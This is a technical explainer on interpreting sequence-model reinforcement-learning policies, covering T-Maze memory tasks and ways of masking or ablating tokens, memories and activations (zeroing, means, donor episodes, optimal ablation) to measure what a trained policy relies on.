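# Masking memory and input tokens to find what a sequence-model policy relies on

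## What is a sequence-model policy, and what does it mean for it to rely on information?

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has received so far. A game-playing agent's policy may turn screen images into button presses, a robot's policy turns camera frames into joint movements, and a language-model agent's policy turns a transcript of instructions and tool results into the next command. A sequence-model policy is a neural network that processes this history as a series of vectors called tokens. Each token stands for a piece of an observation, an action, a word or a stored memory.

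A sequence-model policy usually takes in far more than it needs for any one decision, and researchers can't tell from its design which tokens it used. They find out by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the input, the memory or the internals and measuring the effect. Masking is the kind of ablation that hides chosen tokens from the network.

The Decision Transformer is a good model to have in mind. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a GPT-style network on recorded trajectories and let it output actions directly. Each timestep supplies three tokens: the state the agent observed, the action it took, and the "return-to-go", the total reward still to come. The network reads the last K timesteps, so 3K tokens. Its layers mix these tokens by attention. From each token i a layer computes a query vector $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and outputs

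$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\langle q_i,k_j\rangle}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{\langle q_i,k_l\rangle}}.$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. The causal mask, which restricts the sum to $j\le i$, keeps later tokens out of the computation for earlier ones. A large weight means that much of $v_j$ enters the sum at that layer, but whether this changes the action depends on everything the network does afterwards, so the weights alone don't show what the policy used.

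### A maze with a one-bit cue

Memory matters when the current observation leaves out something the agent needs, a condition called partial observability. The policy then has to choose its action $a_t$ from the history $h_{1:t}$ of observations and past actions. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, an article from the Quebec AI institute Mila, compares two people who each want to open a safe. Alice needs a passcode she set a month ago, so she must remember it. Bob needs a key he picked up a month ago, but he has been able to see it ever since, so he doesn't need to remember anything.

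Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) reduced Alice's problem to its smallest form, the Passive T-Maze. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it sees once which of two goals is correct. It has to remember that one bit until it reaches a junction at the far end, where it turns toward one of the goals. The reward is 1 for the correct goal, with a small penalty for every step on which the agent is behind schedule. A perfect policy earns 1.0. The best policy that sees only the current observation walks the corridor just as well but has to guess at the junction, so it averages 0.5.

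The penalty gives the agent immediate feedback about walking, so failure at the junction points to a problem with memory rather than trouble working out which earlier action earned the reward. In an "active" version, the agent must first take one step the other way to see the cue, and that step isn't rewarded until the end. Transformer agents that solved the passive maze at 1,500 steps failed the active one at 250. Ni and colleagues point out that these agents had enough memory for the task but had not learned to go and look at the cue. A poor score in a memory task is therefore weak evidence of forgetting unless the task rules out this other kind of failure.

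### Where the past can sit

The simplest place for the cue is the context window, the stretch of recent history that the network reads at once. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) call memory short-term if the dependency spans no more steps than the window holds, and long-term otherwise. In the maze task in *Decision Titan* (2026), the models had to remember the cue for six timesteps but had a window of only five, so the task required long-term memory by this definition. The paper reports that a standard Decision Transformer failed and that a version with an added long-term memory solved the maze.

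Memory tokens are vectors that a network writes at one point and reads at a later one. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues, 2023) introduces RATE, a policy that cuts a trajectory into segments and places the same memory tokens before and after each segment. Both copies are necessary because the causal mask lets tokens attend only to what precedes them. The segment's tokens read from the front copy, and the rear copy gathers information from the segment. After some filtering, the rear copy's output becomes the memory for the next segment.

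RATE also caches hidden states, the internal activations that the network computed for earlier segments, so that attention in the current segment can use them. A recurrent network such as an LSTM or a GRU instead has a fixed-size state vector that it updates at every step, and its memory is the information that remains in that vector.

The cue can also persist outside the network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, warn that a robot policy can store information in its own pose. A T-Maze agent in a wide corridor could do the same by staying close to the left wall when the goal is on the left. Every new observation would then show its position, so it could turn correctly even with all its internal memory blanked.

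### Four claims about the cue

With so many places to look, it is easy to find the cue somewhere and conclude too much. Four claims need to be kept apart:

- The cue is present in the input.
- A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on the network's activations, can decode the cue from them.
- The trained policy's behaviour depends on the cue.
- No policy can do the task without the cue.

None of them guarantees the one below it.

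Ni and colleagues distinguish a policy's context length, the amount of history it takes in, from its memory length, the shortest stretch of recent history that determines its choice of action. These lengths can differ greatly. Their LSTM agents received the whole episode, including the cue, but in mazes of 250 steps they still scored below the 0.5 that a memoryless policy gets. That score doesn't show whether the network lost the cue or kept it and turned the wrong way.

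*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) separated these possibilities in a different task. The agent sees a stream of zeros and ones, controls some of them, and earns a reward if the number of ones ends up even. The input contains everything it needs, and a GRU trained with the right answers perfectly tracks the running parity, meaning whether the count of ones so far is even or odd. But when a weak reinforcement-learning method trained the same kind of network from reward alone, a linear probe recovered the parity only one or two percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common state. The network had received the information but did not hold it in a form that could be read out linearly.

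Most mistakes come from inferring that a policy relies on information because that information can be decoded from its activations. Suppose a T-Maze policy always turns left, even though its activations at the junction clearly encode the cue. A probe would decode the cue correctly in every episode, but the policy would choose the correct arm in only half of them. Trained networks do hold more information than they need. Li and colleagues tested policies on a task in which the agent sees several bits, waits, and is then asked to report one. After the query, when one bit is enough, successful policies still held an average of 1.91 bits if they had seen two, and 2.69 if they had seen three.

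This warning is old in language research. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probe accuracy was similar whether or not a network's training task required the probed property. Some recent work is consistent with the warning. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) decodes a language-model agent's upcoming memory needs from its hidden states and explicitly limits its claims to prediction.

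Testing whether a network relies on information that can be decoded from it requires an intervention. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, did this with a recurrent puzzle-solving network. Their probes recovered facts about the state of a puzzle, such as whether a Sudoku row broke the rules, with about 90% accuracy. Deleting the directions in activation space that the probes had found did no more harm than deleting random directions. This is good evidence that the network did not need those directions, but weaker evidence that it did not use the facts, since it may have held them elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe misses.

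Allchin tested five training runs on a task whose state a probe could decode, although the agents controlled it badly. Editing the decoded direction moved the action to the predicted one in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for a random direction of equal size. Two runs were at the random level and three were above it. Runs with the same probe result can evidently differ considerably in how much they use the decoded information.

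A policy can depend on memory even when the task doesn't require it. If a second sign at the junction shows the cue again, one trained policy might still carry the bit from the start and ignore the sign, so that it guesses once its memory is blanked. Another might read the sign and remember nothing. With memory intact, both choose correctly every time, but only the first depends on memory. Li and colleagues specify that memory has to carry information across an interval only if no new observation will restore that information before it is used.

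Past actions can also restore missing information. Ni and colleagues list a benchmark task called Repeat First, with episodes of up to 831 steps, in which the reward depends on the first observation throughout. They put the memory length of an optimal policy at two, presumably because an agent that has just answered correctly can copy its last answer. More generally, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) notes that in environments with hidden state, the missing information may not matter to the task, or may be redundant given what the agent currently sees. The paper therefore counts memory as relevant only if policies trained with memory outperform policies trained without it and the memory influences decisions.

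A task can also require information that a policy does not depend on. In the plain T-Maze, no policy can beat 0.5 without the cue, and a policy stuck at 0.5 may not use the cue.

### Reliance as a difference in score

Reliance, the subject of masking experiments, belongs to the third claim. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected score of a trained policy $\pi$ over many episodes, for instance its total reward or its success rate. The reliance of $\pi$ on a set of tokens $S$ is then

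$$J(\pi)-J(\pi\ \text{with}\ S\ \text{ablated}),$$

with the network's weights the same in both terms. RATE supplies a clean case. It solves the 90-step T-Maze every time, reading it as three segments of 30 steps. When Cherepanov and colleagues replaced its memory tokens with random noise, success fell to 50%. Its reliance on those tokens, under that ablation, is 0.5. The agent still walked to the junction and went wrong only at the turn, which is what one would expect if the memory tokens carried the cue and little else that mattered.

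A reliance value describes one policy, one set of tokens, one way of ablating them and one score. A different score may change its sign. For example, a policy that always turns away from the goal has a success rate of 0. Masking the cue raises that rate to 0.5, so the policy's reliance is −0.5, even though its behaviour depends completely on the cue. A reliance of zero is also ambiguous. Halfway down the corridor, the right action is to keep walking whatever the cue was, so masking the memory there for a single step and then restoring it would give a reliance of zero, even if the policy needs that memory later to choose its turn.

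Statisticians had a similar measure before anyone applied it to policies. It grew out of Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001, which scored a variable by shuffling its values across cases and recording the loss of accuracy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, generalised this to any fixed prediction model $f$. They split the inputs into the variables of interest, $X_1$, and the rest, $X_2$. The model's ordinary expected loss is $e_{\text{orig}}$. Its "switched" loss, $e_{\text{switch}}$, is what it incurs when $X_1$ comes from an independently drawn case while $X_2$ and the outcome stay as they were. Model reliance is the ratio

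$$MR(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}.$$

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on $X_1$, and a value of 2 means that scrambling $X_1$ doubles the loss. Values below 1 can occur when a model gets the direction of a relationship wrong, as the policy that learned the maze backwards did.

The two measures share the idea of holding the trained model fixed, but they differ in ways that matter for agents. A ratio behaves badly when the original loss is close to zero. A T-Maze policy that errs in 2% of episodes, and in 50% after switching, has a model reliance of 25. One that errs in 1% has a model reliance of 50, and for a perfect policy the ratio is undefined. The differences in score are 0.48, 0.49 and 0.50, which seems a fairer description of three policies that all use the cue. (Fisher and colleagues note that one could define their measure as a difference as well.)

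Their definition also specifies the replacement for $X_1$, which is a value drawn from its usual distribution independently of the case at hand. The formula for policies doesn't specify what replaces the "ablated" information, and a zero vector, noise and another episode's memory can give different answers. Lastly, $X_2$ stays fixed in their setting, but an agent's actions determine what it observes next, so hiding one token early in an episode can alter all the tokens that follow.

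Fisher and colleagues also warn that many models may perform almost equally well while relying on quite different inputs, so they compute the range of reliance across all the good models in a class. The same caution applies to policies. In the maze with two signs, reliance on memory would range from 0 to 0.5 among perfect policies, so we would learn little about the others by measuring one.

### Two procedures called ablation

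Machine-learning papers often include an "ablation study" for another purpose, to justify a design. The researchers leave out a component, train the reduced model, and show that it does worse. The ablation study of RATE includes both kinds of test. Cherepanov and colleagues added noise to the memory tokens of a trained network, which tests what that network relies on. They also removed the module that filters memory updates between segments, and tried several alternatives to it. In 900-step mazes, RATE succeeded in 90% of episodes with the filter and 61% without it. In 150-step mazes, both versions succeeded in every episode.

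That comparison is a good argument for including the filter. But the two networks have different weights, and the one without the filter may have learned to handle its memory differently. The corresponding procedure in statistics is to remove a variable and refit the model. Fisher and colleagues call this "algorithm reliance" and observe that it does not measure how much either fitted model relies on the variable. The first thing to check in a table of ablation results is therefore whether its rows come from the same trained weights.

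## How is a token removed, and what does the network receive instead?

Every way of hiding a token puts something in its place, such as a shorter sum, a vector of zeros, an average, or a memory from another episode. Measured reliance therefore mixes the effect of losing the information with the effect of whatever replaced it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing. A replacement may make the network treat the input like some other, ordinary input, or it may conflict with the remaining information and push the network into states that never arose in training. To find what a policy relies on, an experimenter needs to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

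To compare the options, suppose a toy T-Maze policy stores the cue as a single number m, which is +1 when the goal is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. At the junction, the policy turns left if m is above −0.2 and right otherwise. It never makes a mistake when its memory is intact.

### Blocking attention and zeroing vectors

The most direct way to remove a token in a transformer is to stop other tokens from attending to it. The causal mask already works this way. *DropKV* (2026), a paper on saving memory in language models, writes that mask as a matrix of zeros and minus infinities, which the layer adds to its query-key scores. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, a token with a score of minus infinity gets no attention weight, so an experimenter can hide any other token by adding minus infinity to its scores too.

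The remaining weights then have to change, because they must still add up to one. *PeekKV* (2026), which studies which tokens a language model can discard, derives the exact change. The unnormalised weights of the other tokens stay the same, and only the removed token's term drops out of the denominator. If token j had weight $w_j$, every other weight is multiplied by $1/(1-w_j)$.

Take three tokens with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let their value vectors be the single numbers 10, 2 and 4. There are several ways to "remove" the first token:

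| Change to the first token | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 7.0 |
| Attention to it blocked | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Value set to zero | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Key and value both set to zero | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 2.0 |

Blocking and zeroing the value both destroy the number 10, but they leave different outputs. In general, with $z$ the original output,

$$z_{\text{zeroed}}=z-w_jv_j,\qquad z_{\text{blocked}}=\frac{z-w_jv_j}{1-w_j}.$$

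With a zeroed value, the first token still takes 60% of the attention but contributes nothing, so the output is only 0.4 times as large as with blocking. Later layers may never have received such a small output from this layer. Blocking avoids the shrinkage but multiplies the other two tokens' weights by 2.5. If an attention head put most of its weight on the cue and little on the corridor, blocking the cue makes a mixture of corridor tokens the head's whole output.

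A token whose key is set to zero keeps some weight, because its score is 0 and $e^0=1$. How much it keeps depends on the size of the other scores, which the normalised weights don't show. The last row of the table assumes unnormalised weights of 6, 3 and 1. If they had been 60, 30 and 10, the zeroed token would have kept a weight of only 1/41. Zeroing the embedding at the network's input has a different effect, because many networks then add a position vector to it, so the token that reaches the first layer isn't zero. A description of an experiment that zeroes a token is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which vector was zeroed and at which layer.

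*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a network's activations. In the toy policy, m = 0 lies above the threshold of −0.2, so the policy turns left every time its memory is zeroed. It still succeeds in half of its episodes, the same rate as guessing, so the false signal shows up in a count of left and right turns but not in the success rate.

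### Averages, noise and mask tokens

Replacing a token with the dataset mean keeps what all episodes share, such as a constant offset in a memory vector, and removes what distinguishes them. This suits quantities whose average is a typical value, but not the toy memory. When goals are evenly split between left and right, the mean is 0, which this policy never stores. If the goal were on the left in 80% of the episodes, the mean would be 0.6, which the policy would treat as a clear "left".

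The mean also has to come from episodes like those being tested. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares mean ablation in an image classifier with equally large but meaningless perturbations. On enlarged images, the two differed by 0.23 percentage points of accuracy when the means came from images of that size, but the difference disappeared when the means came from smaller images. Averages over expert demonstrations may be just as unsuitable for a policy that visits other situations.

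Replacing a vector with random noise destroys its content, but adding noise to the vector may leave much of the content intact. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the toy memory leaves its sign correct about 98% of the time. Li and Janson call a method "total" only if the replacement is independent of the input, so added noise does not qualify. Noise strong enough to hide the content may also produce vectors far larger than any in training.

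In recurrent policies, the disturbance also spreads to later steps. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) trained agents on simple video games and then put noise into one past frame of recorded episodes. The noise persisted in the recurrent state and changed the estimated value of each action and the preferred action long afterwards. Shuffling the first few frames had similar effects, even though every frame was real and only the order was new. The paper highlights games in which the current frame contains everything the agent needs, so the damage in those games can't come from losing useful information. An experimenter who saw only the changed actions might wrongly conclude that the agent needed its memory of the altered frame.

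A learned mask token is a vector that represents missing content during training. Replacing a token with it removes the token's content but keeps its position, so the input still indicates that something is missing and where. If the network was not trained to respond to this vector, using it is as arbitrary as using a vector of zeros.

### Memories from another episode

The experimenter can also replace a token's vector with the corresponding one from another episode, the donor, so that every number is one the network really produced. If the donor is chosen at random, half of the toy policy's episodes receive the right cue by chance, and success falls to 50%. If the donor always has the opposite cue, the policy turns the wrong way every time, and success falls to 0%. Measured reliance is therefore 0.5 with random donors and 1.0 with opposite-cue donors, although the policy and its memory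 are the same.

This is ordinary spoofing, which the opposite-cue test uses deliberately. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of ablating neurons in a language model: zeros, means, and values taken from an alternative input. The values from the alternative input reduced accuracy the most, which the paper attributes to their being actively misleading. All three methods showed the same general pattern, so conclusions about which components matter may hold across ablation methods even when the measured effects differ in size.

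Vectors taken from real states can also combine into a state that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using an example in which a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc at a distance of $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. A donor memory can be inconsistent with the current observation in the same way, for instance if it comes from an episode in which the agent had already passed the junction. Choosing donors from the same point in the task reduces the problem. Donors can also serve as a control for damage done by masking.

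### Cutting the history short

Shortening the context window removes all old tokens at once, including the cue and the early observations and actions. The remaining tokens are recent and unaltered, but the network normally receives such a short history only at the start of an episode. If a policy with a window of 20 steps receives only five, its input may resemble an episode that has just begun. A Decision Transformer also receives the timestep of each token, and it may never have been trained on step 80 with only five steps of history.

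Resetting a recurrent state has the same problem, but worse. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026), as is usual, each recurrent unit returns to a fixed initial state when a flag marks the start of an episode. A reset in mid-corridor puts the network in that same state. This erases the cue along with everything else the state held, such as an estimate of speed or the time since the start, and it may trigger the actions the policy learned to take at the start of an episode.

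Some of the resulting damage is temporary. *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance* (2026) describes a recurrent network that predicts a synthetic time series rather than acting as a policy. Starting from a zero state caused an initial error, and the network learned to predict accurately only when training ignored about the first dozen outputs. One could therefore reset a T-Maze agent's memory well before the junction. The agent would then have time to rebuild its estimate of its position from new observations, but it could not recover the cue, which it can't observe again.

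### Copies that survive the masking

The examples so far kept the information in one place, but in a transformer it rarely stays there. Suppose a T-Maze policy has two layers. In the first, the token for step 2 attends to the cue at step 1 and copies the bit into its hidden state. At the junction, the experimenter blocks all attention to step 1. The second layer can still attend to step 2 and read the bit there, so the policy turns correctly. The correct turn does not show that the cue was unnecessary.

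A language model doesn't recompute the whole transcript for every new word. It keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, whose contents *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes as vectors derived from the context. In the deeper layers, each vector reflects much more than its own token. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), which tries to reconstruct users' prompts from such caches, notes that inverting the deeper layers recovers mixed information from the context instead of separate tokens. Deleting one token's entries after the model has processed the rest of the transcript therefore leaves traces of that token in the entries of later tokens.

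A short window over cached vectors leaks information in the same way. If each layer attends to the current token and the four before it, information can move four positions per layer, so after four layers the output can depend on a token 16 positions back.

To remove the information itself, the experimenter has to hide the token from the start, at every layer, and recompute everything after it. In RATE, a cue might survive in the memory tokens or the cached hidden states, although the model's fall to chance with noisy memory tokens suggests that the cached states weren't enough to choose the correct turn. If a language-model agent read a password in a tool result and repeated it in its own notes, the experimenter has to hide the notes too. Sometimes it is better to use a narrower intervention and block attention only at the junction, because this tests whether the policy looks up the cue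 directly at that moment.

The gap left by a removed token can carry information. Suppose the sign appears at step 3 when the goal is on the left and at step 4 when it is on the right. If the sign is hidden but the other tokens keep their position numbers, the missing number still indicates where the goal is. Replacing the sign with a mask token leaves the same clue. Renumbering the remaining tokens removes the clue but makes the remaining steps look closer together than they were. The problem is worst when the experimenter chooses tokens by their content, for example by hiding every frame that contains an enemy, because the pattern of gaps then shows when the enemy was there.

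### Inputs unlike those in training

Several of the false signals above are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model is given and those it was trained on. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed how large this problem can be in image classifiers in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed square patches from photographs by blacking them out for a convolutional network and dropping the corresponding tokens for a vision transformer, then compared the two models. The transformer's remaining tokens kept their original positions.

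As the researchers blacked out more patches, the convolutional network increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was gone, the new predictions had little to do with the picture. The transformer mostly kept its original predictions or switched to related ones. The classifier was responding to the black squares as a feature of the image, a distortion that Jain and colleagues call missingness bias.

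This comparison changes both the architecture and the way of removing patches. The paper also tested a transformer with blacked-out pixels, which showed much less bias than the convolutional network but more than a transformer with dropped tokens, so both changes seem to help. Blurring the patches also reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognise what the image showed, so some of that improvement may come from incomplete removal.

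For text, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) ask in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* why such out-of-distribution inputs are a problem at all. Sara Hooker and colleagues had argued that one can't tell whether a fall in performance comes from the lost information or from the distribution shift. Hase and colleagues think this argument is too weak because, they say, for one particular trained model it is clear that replacing the features changed the prediction.

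Their own objection is that people expect a word's importance score to reflect something the model learned from its data, but it may not. Suppose a classifier has trained only on single words, and the experimenter replaces the word with a mask token. Every importance score then depends on the model's response to the mask token, which no training example shaped. That response depends largely on the random starting weights and on design choices, so the score does too.

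This reply seems right to me as logic but incomplete for policies.

If a policy fails when its memory is zeroed, it depends on that memory not being zero. The failure doesn't establish whether the policy uses what the memory contains, which is usually what the experimenter wants to know.

Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and recorded the loss of accuracy. The two methods that reduced accuracy least were blocking attention to the removed words and replacing them with the mask token. With BERT on one task, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Both models were pre-trained with mask tokens, which probably helps explain the result.

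The method that filled the gaps with plausible words from a language model regularly scored more than 10 points below the best method. This complicates the paper's use of accuracy as a stand-in for how unfamiliar the inputs are. Plausible words should look more familiar than a row of masks, but they can change what a sentence means, so accuracy probably reflects both unfamiliarity and changes in meaning.

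More recent tests also show that masking can itself cause errors, and they complicate the proposed remedies. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of masked images that a convolutional network misclassifies but transformers classify correctly when the masked tokens are discarded. But in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a vision transformer that correctly detects a brain tumour, then switches to "healthy" when irrelevant patches are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. They also found that built-in support for missing values can make the bias worse, as it did for a decision-tree model on two medical datasets.

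Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer with and without ablation:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{answer frequencies, ablated}\,\big\|\,\text{answer frequencies, intact}\big).$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the frequencies match. When the toy policy goes from an even split to always turning left, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the success rate stays the same.

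To reduce the bias, they apply a linear correction to the model's output scores, fitted so that predictions on ablated inputs match those on intact ones. This often worked at least as well as retraining, and they conclude that the bias is often superficial. A correction of this kind could restore the toy policy's even split of turns, but not the cue, because the output scores no longer contain it.

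An unfamiliar internal state doesn't always distort the result. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally dormant. A pernicious departure may produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted, but for the wrong reason. Distance from the usual states is therefore a poor guide, by itself, to whether an intervention distorts the result. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions at two neighbouring tokens moved the activations about equally far from normal, but one recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence and the other recovered none.

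One can also check whether the behaviour still makes sense after the ablation. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) studies models whose stored knowledge conflicts with their input, and counts how often an ablated model gives an answer that fits neither. Such answers stayed fairly rare, and excluding them did not change the trend. The equivalent for a T-Maze agent is to count the episodes in which it still reaches the junction.

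### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson propose to let the network settle which replacement is most neutral. Let $M(x)$ be the model's normal output on input $x$, and $M(x,a)$ its output when the component under test has the fixed value $a$. Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the two outputs as close as possible on average:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),M(x)\big),$$

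where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. The weights stay fixed, and gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, searches for $a^*$.

Replacing a component with any constant deletes all the information it carried about the particular input. If one constant increases the loss more than another, the difference must therefore come from spoofing, not deletion. Random replacements drawn independently of the input also delete all this information, and their average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant. Optimal ablation uses the best constant, so it gives the smallest loss of any total ablation.

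Suppose the toy policy chooses left with probability $1/(1+e^{-(10m+2)})$, which is almost 1 at m = 1, almost 0 at m = −1, and one half at m = −0.2. Zeroing the memory gives an 88% chance of turning left in every episode. The loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct turn, is then 1.13. With the memory set to the optimal constant, −0.2, both turns are equally likely and the loss is 0.69. Spoofing therefore added about 0.43 to the loss from zeroing.

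The share can be much larger in real networks. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and feedforward blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, the optimal loss was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 33.0% of the loss from using the mean, and 17.7% of the loss from using a random donor. Most of the loss that these older methods measured on this task evidently did not come from deletion.

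The method has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Every available constant may convey something to the network, so a little spoofing can remain. The best constant also depends on the inputs used to find it. If 80% of the goals were on the left, it would make the network favour left, which is a sensible guess without the cue but not a neutral one. A constant fitted to an agent's recorded episodes may also be a poor choice once the ablated policy visits different places.

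### Policies that trained with masks

Another solution is to include masked inputs in training. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a second copy of every example with most of its words removed. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, the differences between removal methods almost vanished, and accuracy on intact inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average.

For policies, Carroll, Paradise and colleagues (2022), in *Uni[MASK]*, trained a transformer to fill in hidden parts of recorded trajectories. They treat many tasks as patterns of masking. To imitate an expert, for instance, the model receives the past states and actions and predicts the next action. If it also receives the final state, the task becomes reaching a goal. In random-mask training, they draw a masking probability p uniformly between 0 and 1 for each trajectory snippet and hide each state and action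 in it with probability p. They hide the first return-to-go half the time and always hide later ones.

Drawing p anew matters because a fixed probability almost never produces extreme cases. With 20 states and actions and p fixed at one half, all 20 disappear about once in a million snippets. With a uniform p, the probability of hiding exactly n of k items is

$$\int_0^1\binom{k}{n}p^n(1-p)^{k-n}\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1},$$

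so every number from none to all is equally likely, and complete masking happens once in 21 snippets. A network trained like this meets missing tokens constantly and learns to predict from whatever is left. If a T-Maze cue is missing, the prediction that minimises its training loss is an even split between left and right, which is what an experimenter would want a masked policy to fall back on.

Training with independent masking does not necessarily expose the network to every mask. Ten timesteps allow about two million patterns, and independent masking seldom hides only one long block, as an experiment on early memory might. Carroll and colleagues found that their model handled several specific patterns well in a small grid world, which suggests that it generalises across them. Models trained on one pattern did poorly on others.

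A model trained with random masks is a different policy from one trained only to imitate. In a maze where the agent had to infer its own velocity, with five steps of context, the random-mask model earned an average reward of 2.19 when imitating the expert, against 2.66 for the imitation-only model. Fine-tuning the random-mask model on imitation raised its reward to 2.67, but this returns the network to a single masking pattern, so its responses to other patterns may drift again.

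Training with masks may also change what a policy relies on. Carroll and colleagues did not measure this, but the maze with two signs shows how it could happen. Suppose the ordinary policy depends on its memory and ignores the second sign. A policy trained with random masks would learn to use either sign, because the masks would often hide the second and at other times the first. Blanking its memory would then not hurt its performance as long as the second sign was visible. Testing this policy would give a cleaner measurement, but the answer would be wrong for the ordinary policy, which is the one the experimenter set out to study.

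## Should one measure the next action or the whole episode, and over how many episodes?

After choosing a replacement for the hidden tokens, an experimenter can record how the policy's next action changes in a fixed situation, or let the masked policy act for a whole episode and record its score. The two measurements often disagree. Episode scores are closer to what most people care about, but measuring them takes far more data than most robot experiments collect.

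### The next action

Take a history $h$ from a recorded episode and let $\tilde h$ be the same history with some tokens masked. The network gives each action $a$ a probability in both cases. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Sridhar and colleagues applied to answer frequencies, can compare these two distributions as well:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde h)\big)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi(a\mid\tilde h)}.$$

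When one measures only the next action, no action is executed, so the situation is identical with and without the mask, and the experimenter can repeat the comparison at every step of every recording.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, used this measure in a T-Maze with several equally short routes to each goal. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the matching goal. Suau queried each trained policy twice, once with its real stack of past observations and once with the signal bit flipped, and averaged the divergence for each cell over 100 episodes. One agent, trained on raw action values, largely ignored the signal outside the starting cell. It had learned to take the top path after green and the bottom path after purple, so its position revealed the colour afterwards. Another agent, trained on how much better each action was than the average for its situation,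 used the signal throughout the maze.

This difference did not show up in the training maze scores, but it mattered when Suau put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip between the upper and lower cells. Their position then no longer indicated the colour, so the agent that ignored the signal did poorly.

The KL divergence is infinite if masking gives zero probability to an action the intact policy might take. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and never exceeds one bit. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, used it to test the memories of a language-model agent that does household tasks in a text simulation. They replayed past decisions with and without one remembered lesson in the prompt. Most of the 2,785 lessons barely changed which type of action the agent preferred.

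Even a large shift in the policy's action probabilities could help or hurt, since some lessons made successful actions less likely or failed ones more likely. If a policy gives left and right equal probability, a memory that raises left to 90% produces the same divergence as one that raises right to 90%.

### From actions to scores

A standard identity in reinforcement learning, which Yin and colleagues apply to memory, connects the two measurements. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the masked policy, and let $Q^\pi(h,a)$ be the reward still to come if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows the intact policy. Then

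$$J(\tilde\pi)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\sum_t\sum_a\big(\tilde\pi(a\mid h_t)-\pi(a\mid h_t)\big)\,Q^{\pi}(h_t,a)\Big].$$

Changing the action probabilities affects the score only if the actions differ in value. The score is also averaged over the histories that the masked policy reaches, which may differ greatly from the recorded ones.

Suppose a policy in a 90-step T-Maze takes the correct turn 99% of the time with its memory intact and 50% of the time with it masked. The divergence between the masked and unmasked action distributions is 0.64 at the junction and zero in the corridor, so its average over the episode is only 0.007. A policy that switches between equally short routes when masked could have a much higher average and lose no reward.

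### Small errors over a long episode

If each step has the same independent probability $\varepsilon$ of a fatal mistake, the share of episodes that survive $T$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. Over 200 steps, 82% of episodes survive with an error rate of 0.1%, and 37% survive with a rate of 0.5%. This difference of 0.4 percentage points is easy to miss when measuring single actions, but it more than halves the success rate.

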